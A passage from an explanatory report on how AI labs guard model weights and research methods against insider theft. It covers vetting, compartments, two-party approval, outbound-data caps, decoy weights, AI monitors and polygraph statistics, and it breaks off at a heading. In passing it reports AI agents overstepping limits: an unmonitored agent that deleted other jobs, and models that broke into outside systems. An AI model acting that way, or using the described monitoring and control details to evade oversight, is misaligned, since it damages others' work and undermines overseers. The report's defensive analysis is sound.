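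Federal rules allow contractors to request only the clearances a contract requires and forbid them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. A lab with one classified contract therefore cannot request clearances for several hundred researchers who work on its commercial models.

The government could help vet company staff without giving them security clearances. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of help, but does not specify whether officials would search their own records for a company, advise on individual candidates or only train the company's investigators.

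*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* favours a system in which the government keeps the sensitive information and gives the lab a recommendation about access. That would solve Lyons's problem with the copy of the report, but a candidate could lose a job because of secret evidence, without the written reasons and appeal that people refused a clearance can usually get. A government that gives such advice should also give candidates a way to challenge it.

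The SL5 draft describes its five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but it lists as an open question whether private vetting alone can ever be enough against the most capable states. It says a formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation.

### A candidate with debts and family abroad

Suppose an American citizen applies to a San Francisco AI lab for a job on the team that runs the servers storing its model weights. He owes $180,000 from a failed business, and some of it is long overdue. His parents and brother live in a country whose intelligence services often recruit engineers abroad, and his brother works for a state-owned telephone company.

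If the candidate were applying for a Top Secret government job, investigators would ask how often he speaks to his brother and whether he sends money home, and they could search intelligence records that no company can see. An adjudicator could excuse his debts, like the NSA applicant's old loan, if the business failed through bad luck and he is keeping to a repayment plan. The brother's job would be harder to discount because the candidate can't change it. The adjudicator could deny him access or grant it on a condition such as regular proof of repayment.

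The lab has fewer ways to find out. In the interview, it can ask him about other jobs and payments from foreign governments. After a conditional offer, and with his permission, it can buy a credit report, because the job involves trade secrets. The report will probably show the overdue American debts but not a loan from an uncle overseas. The lab may ask how the debts arose, but if the answer involves an illness, the interviewer should not ask about the diagnosis, because disability law restricts medical questions.

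If a lab questions a candidate about his relatives because of his name or accent, it risks a claim of national-origin discrimination. It is safer to ask every candidate for the post the same questions, such as whether a foreign official has ever approached them and whether anyone could put pressure on them through their family. The lab has few ways to check the answers, however. It can't interview a relative's colleagues, and if it hires an outside firm to report on the family, the candidate might be entitled to a copy on request.

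| | Government adjudicator | Private lab in California |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | Sworn form, credit check, interviews | Credit report with consent; questions to the candidate |
| Family abroad | Detailed questions about each relative; intelligence records | Same questions for all candidates; public records |
| Polygraph | Some agencies require one | May not ask for one at hiring |
| If doubt remains | Must refuse, or attach a condition where the rules allow | May hire, refuse or change the job, within discrimination law |
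| If refused | Usually written reasons and an appeal | A copy of any outside report relied on; no general right of appeal |

The lab has options that the adjudicator lacks. A signing bonus could clear much of his debt before he starts, whereas a government salary might take a decade to do so. If he declared bankruptcy after joining, federal law would stop the lab from firing him solely for that. Money won't protect his brother from threats, but he could more easily report one to a security officer he trusts.

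The lab can also limit what the job lets him do. It could hire him to maintain the machines and require a second person to approve anything that copies or moves the weights, as the SL5 draft recommends for critical operations. An adjudicator mainly has to decide whether to trust him with access. A lab can hire him without fully settling that question if its systems would stop him from taking the weights alone.

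## How do AI companies limit and monitor what staff can reach?

Vetting can't establish that everyone with access is honest, so labs also limit what each person could take and record what people do. Most of these measures have precedents in government. Outsiders know about OpenAI's measures mainly from newspaper reports based on unnamed sources. Anthropic has published long descriptions of its own measures, with some details redacted.

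### Tents and closed buildings

OpenAI compartmentalizes projects in "tents". Employees may see a project only if the company has specifically cleared them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, project members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

The *Financial Times* described the tents in July 2025. According to a summary in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had sped up its security work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident. The tent around the o1 model predates DeepSeek's release, since o1 came out in September 2024. A tent also would not have prevented the distillation that OpenAI accuses DeepSeek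 of, because anyone who can query a model can distill it.

Some staff found OpenAI's early rules almost unworkable. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the rules. Governments deal with the same problem by dividing large compartments into smaller ones, so an engineer who needs one component doesn't have to learn the whole design.

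On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists similar non-binding plans from October 2024 for several internal clearance levels, with separate permissions for each role. The levels would cover training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before a training run). The company's July 2026 policy mentions "regular-clearance" staff, so the company apparently has at least one higher level. Anthropic's clearances are unrelated to government security clearances.

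Companies also use physical barriers to enforce the lists. Constantin reported that by November 2026, OpenAI had "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and kept private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta is applying the government's need-to-know principle, under which high rank alone doesn't grant access.

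The government's secure rooms are built to keep sound and radio signals in as well as people out. Nothing in press reports suggests that the labs' offices go that far. OpenAI requires fingerprint scans in some areas, according to Maginative. A fingerprint is harder for someone else to use than a badge. At Google, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

A closed room offers little protection if someone has hidden a microphone in it. In 1952, American officials found a Soviet listening device in a carved wooden seal that had hung in their ambassador's Moscow residence for years. Governments now sweep sensitive rooms with instruments that detect radio transmissions and hidden electronics. In 2024, Anthropic was planning regular sweeps, with extra ones around particular events or threats. OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in 2026, but the company has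 not explained what led them to look there.

### Two people for every request

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, is the fullest public account of how a lab guards its model weights. It describes some of more than 100 new controls. One of these, two-party control, requires a second person to approve an employee's request for access to the weights. The employee must give a reason for the request and use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Access expires automatically after a limited time.

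The US military has long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, so that nobody is ever alone with one. In 2013, the NSA announced a similar rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had done that job, copied a vast number of secret files.

With two-party control, a hacker who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights through that account alone, and a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Security staff also have less to watch, and each access request is recorded with a reason and the names of two people. One more login wouldn't stand out if hundreds of people could open the weights whenever they liked.

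Approval only works if the approver pays attention. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a different kind of approval, in which employees check commands before AI coding agents run them. It judged these checks weak, probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop looking closely. Requests for access to weights are presumably much rarer, which should help approvers take them seriously.

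### Limits on what leaves the network

Anthropic also caps the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, as RAND had recommended. Anthropic calls this its most unusual control, since many of the others are common at security-conscious companies. The cap is meant to give security staff time to react if someone reaches the weights without permission despite two-party control.

The cap that RAND suggested was so low that a full copy of the weights would take centuries to leak. A lab that notices leaks quickly can allow much more traffic. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and a thief needs only a tenth of that, or 200 gigabytes. If security staff take a week to notice and stop an unusual flow, any cap below about 1.2 gigabytes an hour will keep the thief from getting enough. If they need only half a week, the lab can double the cap. Researchers have to move large amounts of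 data in their ordinary work, so faster detection makes the cap less inconvenient for them.

Anthropic has not published its limit on how fast data can leave its systems. In 2025 it called the controls preliminary and said it hoped to make the limit strict enough that removing model weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company. To set limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them spot unusual activity.

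A stricter approach is to block all outgoing connections unless someone has approved them. OpenAI had adopted this "deny-by-default" rule by July 2025, and Anthropic has since applied it to its computing clusters, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The strictest approach is an air gap, in which a computer has no connection to outside networks. Governments keep classified networks separate from the internet, and Maginative reports that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on offline computers.

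Air-gapped networks, which are isolated from other networks, slow down work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) said in May that it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

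Several smaller controls support the cap. Employees' computers run only company-approved software, which blocks most malicious programs. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and people with special privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders. Its 2024 plans included fake model weights. Employees have no reason to open them, so an alert from one is seldom a false alarm.

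### Which insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It does not cover governments that target Anthropic specifically, "sophisticated" insiders, or insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic counts anyone with access to the systems that process the weights as a sophisticated insider, including people who can only request temporary access. Its standard therefore does not cover theft by anyone who can reach the weights through two-party control. The second approval must make theft harder for these people, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop them.

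Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It had previously applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the footnote change as minor, but it was significant for insider risk. The standard no longer covered an engineer with access to model weights who acts alone, or a receptionist being blackmailed by a foreign government.

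Anthropic left states and the insiders they recruit out of its new standard because it designed the standard mainly to keep people with basic scientific training from using a stolen model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also expected tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm a state could already do. This reasoning doesn't cover governments that want the weights for their commercial or strategic value. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, its announcement of the standard, Anthropic promised further work on more sophisticated insiders.

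### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions listed required controls for each safety level, which Anthropic said it had found too rigid. The company now sets public goals, reports on its progress, and separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But outsiders no longer have a fixed list of controls to check the company against.

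Anthropic's advice to the industry covers the insiders it excludes from its own standard. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that once AI could replace a company's researchers or greatly speed up their work, even malicious employees with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies would probably need compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. They would also need security at roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these recommendations alone.

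Anthropic's practical changes went further than its promises. In April, it made security a company-wide priority because its new Mythos model was attractive to well-resourced attackers and its staff were using far more AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic says the effort reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. The company therefore has to trust fewer people, regardless of what its policy's footnotes exclude.

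OpenAI's recent public statements concern its models more than its staff. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the company has introduced isolated test environments and what it calls "universal monitoring" of its Astra model's work as an agent, including during training. These measures followed incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Isolated environments may also make it harder for a person to remove a model, though OpenAI didn't build them for that purpose.

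### From an alert to an interview

Labs don't publish their procedures for investigating employees. Their job advertisements, Anthropic's plans and ordinary corporate practice give a good idea of the usual steps, though the order varies.

Most cases begin with an alert from software. Computers automatically log who signed in, which files they opened and where they sent data. In 2024, Anthropic planned to bring the important logs into one system that searches them, raises alerts and keeps a file on each case. Data-loss-prevention software checks emails, uploads and copies to USB sticks for protected material. Behaviour analytics software compares people's activity with their own past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs, and can flag someone who suddenly opens ten times as many documents as usual.

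Suppose the software detects that an engineer's work laptop sent four gigabytes to a personal storage account one evening. An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a backup of family photographs or a transfer a manager had approved. The analyst also has to rule out the possibility that a hacker had taken over the laptop.

Door and travel records help show whether the engineer was the person using the account. If the engineer's badge opened a door in San Francisco at six and somebody logged in from Singapore at seven, someone else was using either the badge or the account. If travel records put the engineer in Singapore that week, someone else used the badge. Investigators then compare the upload with other events. It looks more suspicious if the engineer resigned on Wednesday, and less so if the same files go to the same place every month as part of a project.

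If the upload still looks suspicious, investigators copy the logs and the laptop's contents before anyone can change them. They tell as few people as possible, to avoid warning the employee or starting a rumour that could ruin someone innocent. Lawyers advise on what the company may examine. It can normally search its own laptop, but whether it can search an employee's personal phone is much less clear.

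Investigators must then choose when to talk to the engineer. An early interview can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it also alerts a thief, who may destroy evidence or leave the country. Interviewers often ask open questions before they reveal what they found in the logs, so that the engineer can volunteer an innocent explanation but has to commit to any false one before hearing the evidence. A company lawyer who takes part should make clear that they represent the company, not the engineer. In California, the company needs the engineer's consent to record a confidential interview.

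Many such cases probably end with the engineer deleting the files and repeating a training course. If the engineer broke a rule, personnel staff decide whether to warn or dismiss the engineer. If the files contain trade secrets, the company's lawyers can demand the files' return or sue.

If a foreign government may be involved, the company has good reason to call the FBI, which may already know who the engineer's contact is. But the company then loses some control over timing and publicity. Agents may want the engineer to stay in the job while they gather evidence. The company's investigators also have to be careful about taking instructions from the FBI. If the FBI directs a search, a court may treat it as a government search, which usually requires a warrant.

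All of this depends on having records. Anthropic's August risk report describes an incident, not involving spying, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started another, which deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the second agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but nobody can confirm this because neither the agents nor the employee's use of AI was monitored. Staff learned of the agents only because of the damage, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is.

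People outside the company also report misuse. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

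### AI models as monitors

Labs use AI models to check far more records than their investigators could read. Anthropic has described one system in detail, though it monitors AI agents rather than people. In February 2026 it covered more than 90 per cent of employees and checked at least a tenth of the code changes and commands that Claude produced for them. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, another tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

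In one test, the first model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic had found no action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was worried about, so nearly all the weekly flags were false alarms or minor matters. The system is useful mainly because it reduces a huge number of records to an amount one person can read.

Anthropic plans to use similar methods on its staff. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", where "insiders" means both humans and AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It has not publicly defined "concerning behavior".

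Monitoring AI agents already overlaps with monitoring staff. When an engineer works mostly through an agent, a record of the agent's actions also shows what the engineer asked for. A lab that monitors agents to catch a misbehaving model therefore collects much of what it needs to monitor the engineer.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

The table gives a rough judgement of what each measure can protect.

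| Measure | Government model | Weights | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | Compartments | Some protection | The main defence |
| Closed buildings | Secure rooms for intelligence work | Some protection | Some protection |
| Sweeps for listening devices | Sweeps of embassies and secure rooms | Almost none | Good protection for conversations |
| Two-person approval | Two-person rule for nuclear weapons | Strong | Almost none |
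| Outbound-data limits | Separate classified networks | Strong | Almost none |
| Log monitoring | Agency insider-threat teams | Strong | Some protection for documents, none for memory |

The strongest measures work because model weights are large and rarely opened. They protect methods less well, because researchers use methods all the time and can describe one in a few pages. A five-page description is perhaps 15 kilobytes, so someone could copy it out in just over two minutes even under RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. Researchers also remember methods, so a lab can't require a second signature each time they use one or take the knowledge back when they resign.

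Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a thousand would steal for an outsider in a given year. If taking the weights requires two dishonest people, and their dishonesty is unrelated, the chance that a particular pair would do it is one in a million. Passing on a method takes only one person, and the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent if 1,000 people know the method and about 2 per cent if 20 do.

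A tent therefore protects one secret well, but it does less to protect the company as a whole. A lab that divides the same 1,000 people into 50 tents of 20 still has a 63 per cent chance of losing something during the year, although a single thief would get only one method instead of all fifty.

Public descriptions of lab security are mostly about protecting model weights, which is easier than protecting research methods. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only weights, and Anthropic says its other intellectual property is part of a wider programme, which it doesn't describe. Labs may be reluctant to explain how they guard their methods, or they may have fewer protections for them.

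Secrecy about methods also works only for a limited time, because competitors work on the same problems. OpenAI kept o1 inside a tent and released it in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model that reasoned in a similar way and a paper describing its training. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek relied partly on distillation, but no one has shown that DeepSeek needed a spy. A tent may protect a lead of only a few months, and a lab has to weigh that against the work its researchers could have done together.

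## How well can an insider-threat programme find a spy?

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies. Its screening method catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, which is better than any real method has been shown to do on real spies. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the spies and about 100 of the 4,995 honest employees, so only about 4 per cent of the people it flags are spies.

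The result is poor because the base rate, the share of spies among the people screened, is so low. For half the flagged people to be spies, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one honest employee in 1,100. With one spy instead of five, fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged would be spies. With no spies, the lab would still have 100 suspects, almost as many as with five.

A second screen can greatly increase the share of suspects who are spies. If it has the same error rates as the first and is fully independent of it, about four spies and two honest employees will fail both, so 67 per cent of the remaining suspects are spies. However, the lab then catches 81 per cent of its spies instead of 90.

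Real screens are rarely independent, because they tend to go wrong about the same people. Software that checks file transfers will flag an engineer who moves large datasets at night, and so will software that checks working hours. A reviewer who knows that the first screen flagged someone may also be more likely to see guilt. If the second screen flags half of the 100 honest employees again, the share of spies among the suspects rises only to about 7.5 per cent. Different screens may also miss the same spies, since someone who copies nothing will get past every tool that looks for copying.

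The most useful second check therefore draws on a different kind of evidence, such as a manager's account of what the engineer was working on. If each inquiry takes half a day, the lab can look into all its suspects in about 50 working days. That is a reasonable amount of work to find four spies, provided the inquiries are discreet, but suspending everyone the first screen flags would do great harm.

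Screening also works better on a smaller group. Suppose a lab knows that one of the 50 people who understood a training method leaked it. The same screen would have a 90% chance of flagging the leaker and would flag one innocent person on average, so nearly half of those flagged would be guilty. Compartments, which restrict each secret to a small group, therefore make a theft much easier to investigate.

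### The 2003 polygraph study

The best-known study of this problem is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests, particularly for screening staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily changes while an examiner asks questions. Private labs in the United States can seldom use one, but the council's calculations apply to any screening method of similar accuracy.

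The council's committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime that some participants had committed and had to lie about. Only four added general questions like those in security screening. The committee thought most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding. It also thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in real use.

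It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested had no training in beating them, and that screening would probably be less accurate. An honest employee may not know whether a half-remembered conversation counts as revealing a secret, and may feel deceptive while answering truthfully. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily changes as lying.

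To illustrate, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The committee thought this was higher than a polygraph could reach in practice.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Spies among all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
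| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

Agencies seemed to prefer the lenient setting. The Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 per cent, had produced a significant response or substantive information. A lenient test wrongly flags few honest staff, but most spies pass it. The National Research Council found that security officials widely believed passing "cleared" a person. It considered this belief dangerous because it could lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

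Strict screening can also harm staff. A commission under the former FBI director William Webster found that several hundred CIA officers at one point had unresolved polygraph results. Some were in effect suspended for years, and the commission described "a devastating effect on morale".

The council judged polygraphs too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used them anyway, it wanted a bad result to lead to further investigation and never to decide a case alone. It was less negative about using them to investigate a known incident. A test with an accuracy index of 0.80 can be set to catch half of all liars. If half the suspects in an investigation are guilty, 81 per cent of those who fail this test will be guilty. If one in 1,000 employees screened is guilty, the figure falls to 0.4 per cent.

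Later research has not strengthened the case for polygraph screening. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer studies of the most common type of test and found that the council's conclusions still stood. Agencies still kept using the polygraph for screening. Congress had told the Energy Department to revise its programme in light of the council's work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed options from expanding the programme to ending screening.

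Polygraphs have missed some spies and helped catch others. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, describes how Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs during her training in 1985. She later passed a real one at the Defense Intelligence Agency. But Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, did not pass a routine test in October 1995. That led investigators to watch him and examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him thirteen months after the test. In his case the test served as the start of an inquiry, as the council later recommended.

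### Can monitoring software do better?

Researchers have published many programs that search computer logs for dishonest insiders. They are hard to test because real cases are rare and companies hardly ever release their employees' logs. Much of the research therefore uses synthetic data from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University, which generated records of logins, emails, web visits and USB use at imaginary companies.

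In one popular version of the CERT data, 70 of the 1,000 imaginary employees are malicious. If the screen from the start of this section were used on them, 77 per cent of the people it flagged would be guilty. At the lab, where one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the share was 4 per cent. The screen would be equally accurate in both places, and the shares differ because the lab has far fewer spies to find. CERT also produced a more realistic version with five malicious employees among 4,000, but there, finding or missing one of the five changes the catch rate by 20 percentage points.

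A deeper problem is that the ordinary behaviour of invented employees is usually more regular than that of real engineers, who change projects, start huge training runs and work from their parents' house over the holidays. The malicious employees follow a handful of scripts, so a detection program can score well by learning the scripts. Tests on synthetic data are useful for rejecting programs that miss even an obvious theft, but they are a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company should expect.

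A 2013 study led by Ted Senator of the contractor SAIC came closer to real conditions. It used two months of computer records from about 5,500 employees of a real company, to which a separate group had added simulated misconduct. The best result was an accuracy index of about 0.98, well above anything the council thought likely for polygraphs. This is encouraging because the employees' ordinary behaviour was real. But the misconduct was still simulated, and picking the best of many results usually overstates a method's accuracy.

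Anthropic's test of its monitoring of AI agents also used simulated attacks and has the same limitation. The people who design a simulated attack can include only methods they have thought of. None of the leading labs has published the two figures that matter most: how many of its own staff its tools flag, and how many of those people turn out to have done something serious.

### Four insiders whom the agencies missed

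American agencies have had polygraphs, background investigations and access to secret intelligence, and some insiders have still lasted for years.

| Insider | Employer | Time before exposure | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Nearly 9 years | A search for the cause of lost agents, then bank records |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 21 years, with breaks | A file bought from a former Russian officer |
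| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor | About a year | His own disclosures to journalists |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard | More than a year | Secret files that spread online |

Ames began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He gave away the names of Soviet and eastern European agents working for the United States and its allies, at least ten of whom were killed or jailed, according to Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*. Colleagues had reported his drinking, he had allegedly broken agency rules, and he suddenly had enough money to pay $540,000 in cash for a house. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

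The CIA knew early on that something was wrong because its agents were disappearing. Its investigators eventually noticed that Aldrich Ames had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. His bank records became incriminating only after someone had a reason to compare them with the dates of his meetings. The FBI arrested him outside his Virginia home on 21 February 1994, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) recounts.

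Hanssen was even better at avoiding suspicion, partly because catching spies was his job. He began spying in November 1979, three years after joining the FBI, and continued on and off until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003) reported that he often used the Bureau's case-management system to find secrets and to follow the Bureau's efforts against him. A lab's own investigators would have the same advantage, since they know which behaviour sets off an alarm and can read the case files.

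In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash, but nothing came of it. The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph in his 25 years there, but the council's committee thought that even three tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

The hunt for Hanssen also shows how a false alarm can harm an innocent person. Investigators wrongly settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, and the agency put him on leave for about a year and a half. The FBI identified Hanssen only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on the spy that included a recording of his voice, which no AI lab could have done.

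Snowden's case is harder to interpret. He began copying files in about the summer of 2012 and made his disclosures in June 2013. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) called them the most damaging public release of secrets in the history of American intelligence. The committee estimated that he copied 1.5 million documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Intelligence Committee report summary*, it also said he had exaggerated his résumé and stolen the answers to a test.

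Snowden and other critics deny the committee's conclusions (The Intercept, *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods*, 2016). Even if the committee is right about his past, a padded résumé is a very weak sign that someone will give secrets to the press. The copying was a better clue, but the NSA failed to act on it in time. There is no public proof that he worked for a foreign government, so a programme designed to find recruited spies might have cleared him.

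Teixeira, a junior airman in Massachusetts, began posting classified material in early 2022 on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Members of his unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. An Air Force investigation found that some deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The Independent wrote that his supervisors didn't know he was posting secrets, but between July 2022 and January 2023 they saw conduct they should have reported.

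The Air Force opened its investigation in April 2023, after the files spread from the closed Discord server to Twitter and other networks. It later disciplined 15 people, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. By then, agencies had been required to run insider-threat programmes for more than ten years.

We can't estimate how often programmes catch spies from four notorious failures, because people remember the cases that went badly. The four cases do show that warnings often existed but led to no effective action. Investigating every warning isn't a simple fix, since most drinkers and résumé-padders are not spies. Teixeira's colleagues stayed quiet because they expected a heavy-handed response, and a programme that treats every tip as an accusation will receive fewer tips.

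### What known spies have in common

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences after 1947. She used public sources to compare people whose offences began before 1980, in the 1980s, and from 1990 to 2015. She includes leakers, unregistered agents of foreign governments and people who broke export controls, as well as traditional spies.

Money was the most common motive in every period, but its share fell from 45 per cent of recorded motives in the 1980s to 28 per cent after 1990. In that latest group, loyalty to another country or cause made up 22 per cent, a wish to please someone 16 per cent, disgruntlement 15 per cent and a desire for recognition 13 per cent. Coercion made up only 2 per cent. That figure may understate the risk of coercion at labs, because Herbig studied only Americans and many lab researchers have family abroad.

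Financial checks would miss many of the recent offenders. Of the 50 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, some because the authorities caught them before they were paid and others because they acted from conviction. Ames's spending would have stood out, but nobody paid Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for three decades because he admired its revolution.

Training staff to recognise foreign recruiters would also miss many spies. In the latest group, 59 per cent volunteered, and friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 who were recruited.

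Herbig gives no count of people who began spying only after being hired. The closest figure is that 138 of the 209, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began, so the government had already investigated them and decided to trust them. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of nine is unknown. These numbers are only a rough guide to when people turned to spying. Cuban intelligence recruited Myers before telling him to look for a job with access to secrets, and many of the 62 without clearances were accomplices of someone who had access or former employees who relied on memory. Still, the figure supports checking people again after they join.

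The study has no comparison group of employees who didn't spy, which seriously limits its use for building a screen. Disgruntlement is a useful warning sign only if it is more common among spies than among their colleagues. Even if spies were five times as likely as other people to be angry with their employer, nearly all the angry employees would still be honest, because spies are so rare.

Herbig finds some improvement over time. In the earliest group, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent in the latest. The authorities intercepted 28 per cent of the latest group before they passed anything on, up from 9 per cent in the earliest. Part of the fall in long spying careers may be an artefact of the data, which could not include someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes for Cuba, became an agent in 1983, but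 her indictment became public only in 2013.

Surveillance and tips made up roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each period. The surveillance figure is a poor guide to what first raised suspicion, since investigators usually start watching people they already suspect. Herbig also warns that governments conceal or even falsify how they caught someone, to protect their sources.

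Spies have relied more on memory to carry information over time, which should worry labs because their researchers carry training methods in their heads. Memory accounted for 5 per cent of the ways spies carried information in the earliest group and 14 per cent in the latest. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down classified details from memory for people he believed were Russian agents but who were from the FBI. The FBI had become suspicious after he travelled to Belarus and posted about it online.

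### Deterrence and denied access

Defenders of insider-threat programmes reply that catch rates are the wrong measure because they leave out the thefts a programme prevents. An employee who considers copying files but decides the risk is too great leaves no record, and neither does one who would have taken the model weights but had no way to reach them. On this view, a programme that never catches anyone might still be effective.

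The reply has some merit. The council thought that polygraphs probably deterred some misconduct and led some people to confess, and officials from several agencies told its committee that the tests revealed more disqualifying behaviour than background checks did. But people may confess because they believe the polygraph works, whether or not it does. The committee was also "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" on what produces deterrence. A programme can also deter honest candidates who fear a false accusation.

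A lab also cannot count spies to find out whether its programme works. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal for an outsider in a given year, and a programme halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 employees with the programme and 47,000 without it for a year, and discover every theft.

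A lab could instead test deterrence on more common misconduct, such as sending company documents to personal accounts. It could keep the same logs on everyone, introduce its new warnings and interviews in randomly chosen teams first, and compare the rates in the two groups. If the rate fell only in the teams with the new measures, that would be good evidence that they discourage careless or opportunistic employees. It would be weaker evidence that they deter a trained agent, who has stronger motives and better advice.

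Denied access is much easier to test. A lab could ask trusted employees to try to remove a decoy file that resembles the weights, without telling the staff who watch the alarms. It would record how many succeeded and how long it took to catch the others. Some of the testers should know the monitoring system well, as Hanssen did. The lab should also count how many uninvolved employees came under suspicion. An outside body would judge the results best. The council wanted much of the research on lie detection to be run by organisations with no operational role in it and no commitment to a particular technique.

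A test like this measures whether the theft is possible and doesn't require guessing how many spies there are. After months of studying the polygraph, the council's committee similarly welcomed any policy that made an agency less dependent on screening its employees, since a spy who passes every test can do less harm with access to less.

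## What does tighter security do to research and dissent inside a lab?

Restricting access reduces the harm a spy can do, but it also limits what honest researchers can learn from each other and whom they can ask for help. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after its security team investigated a suspected leak. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

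### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

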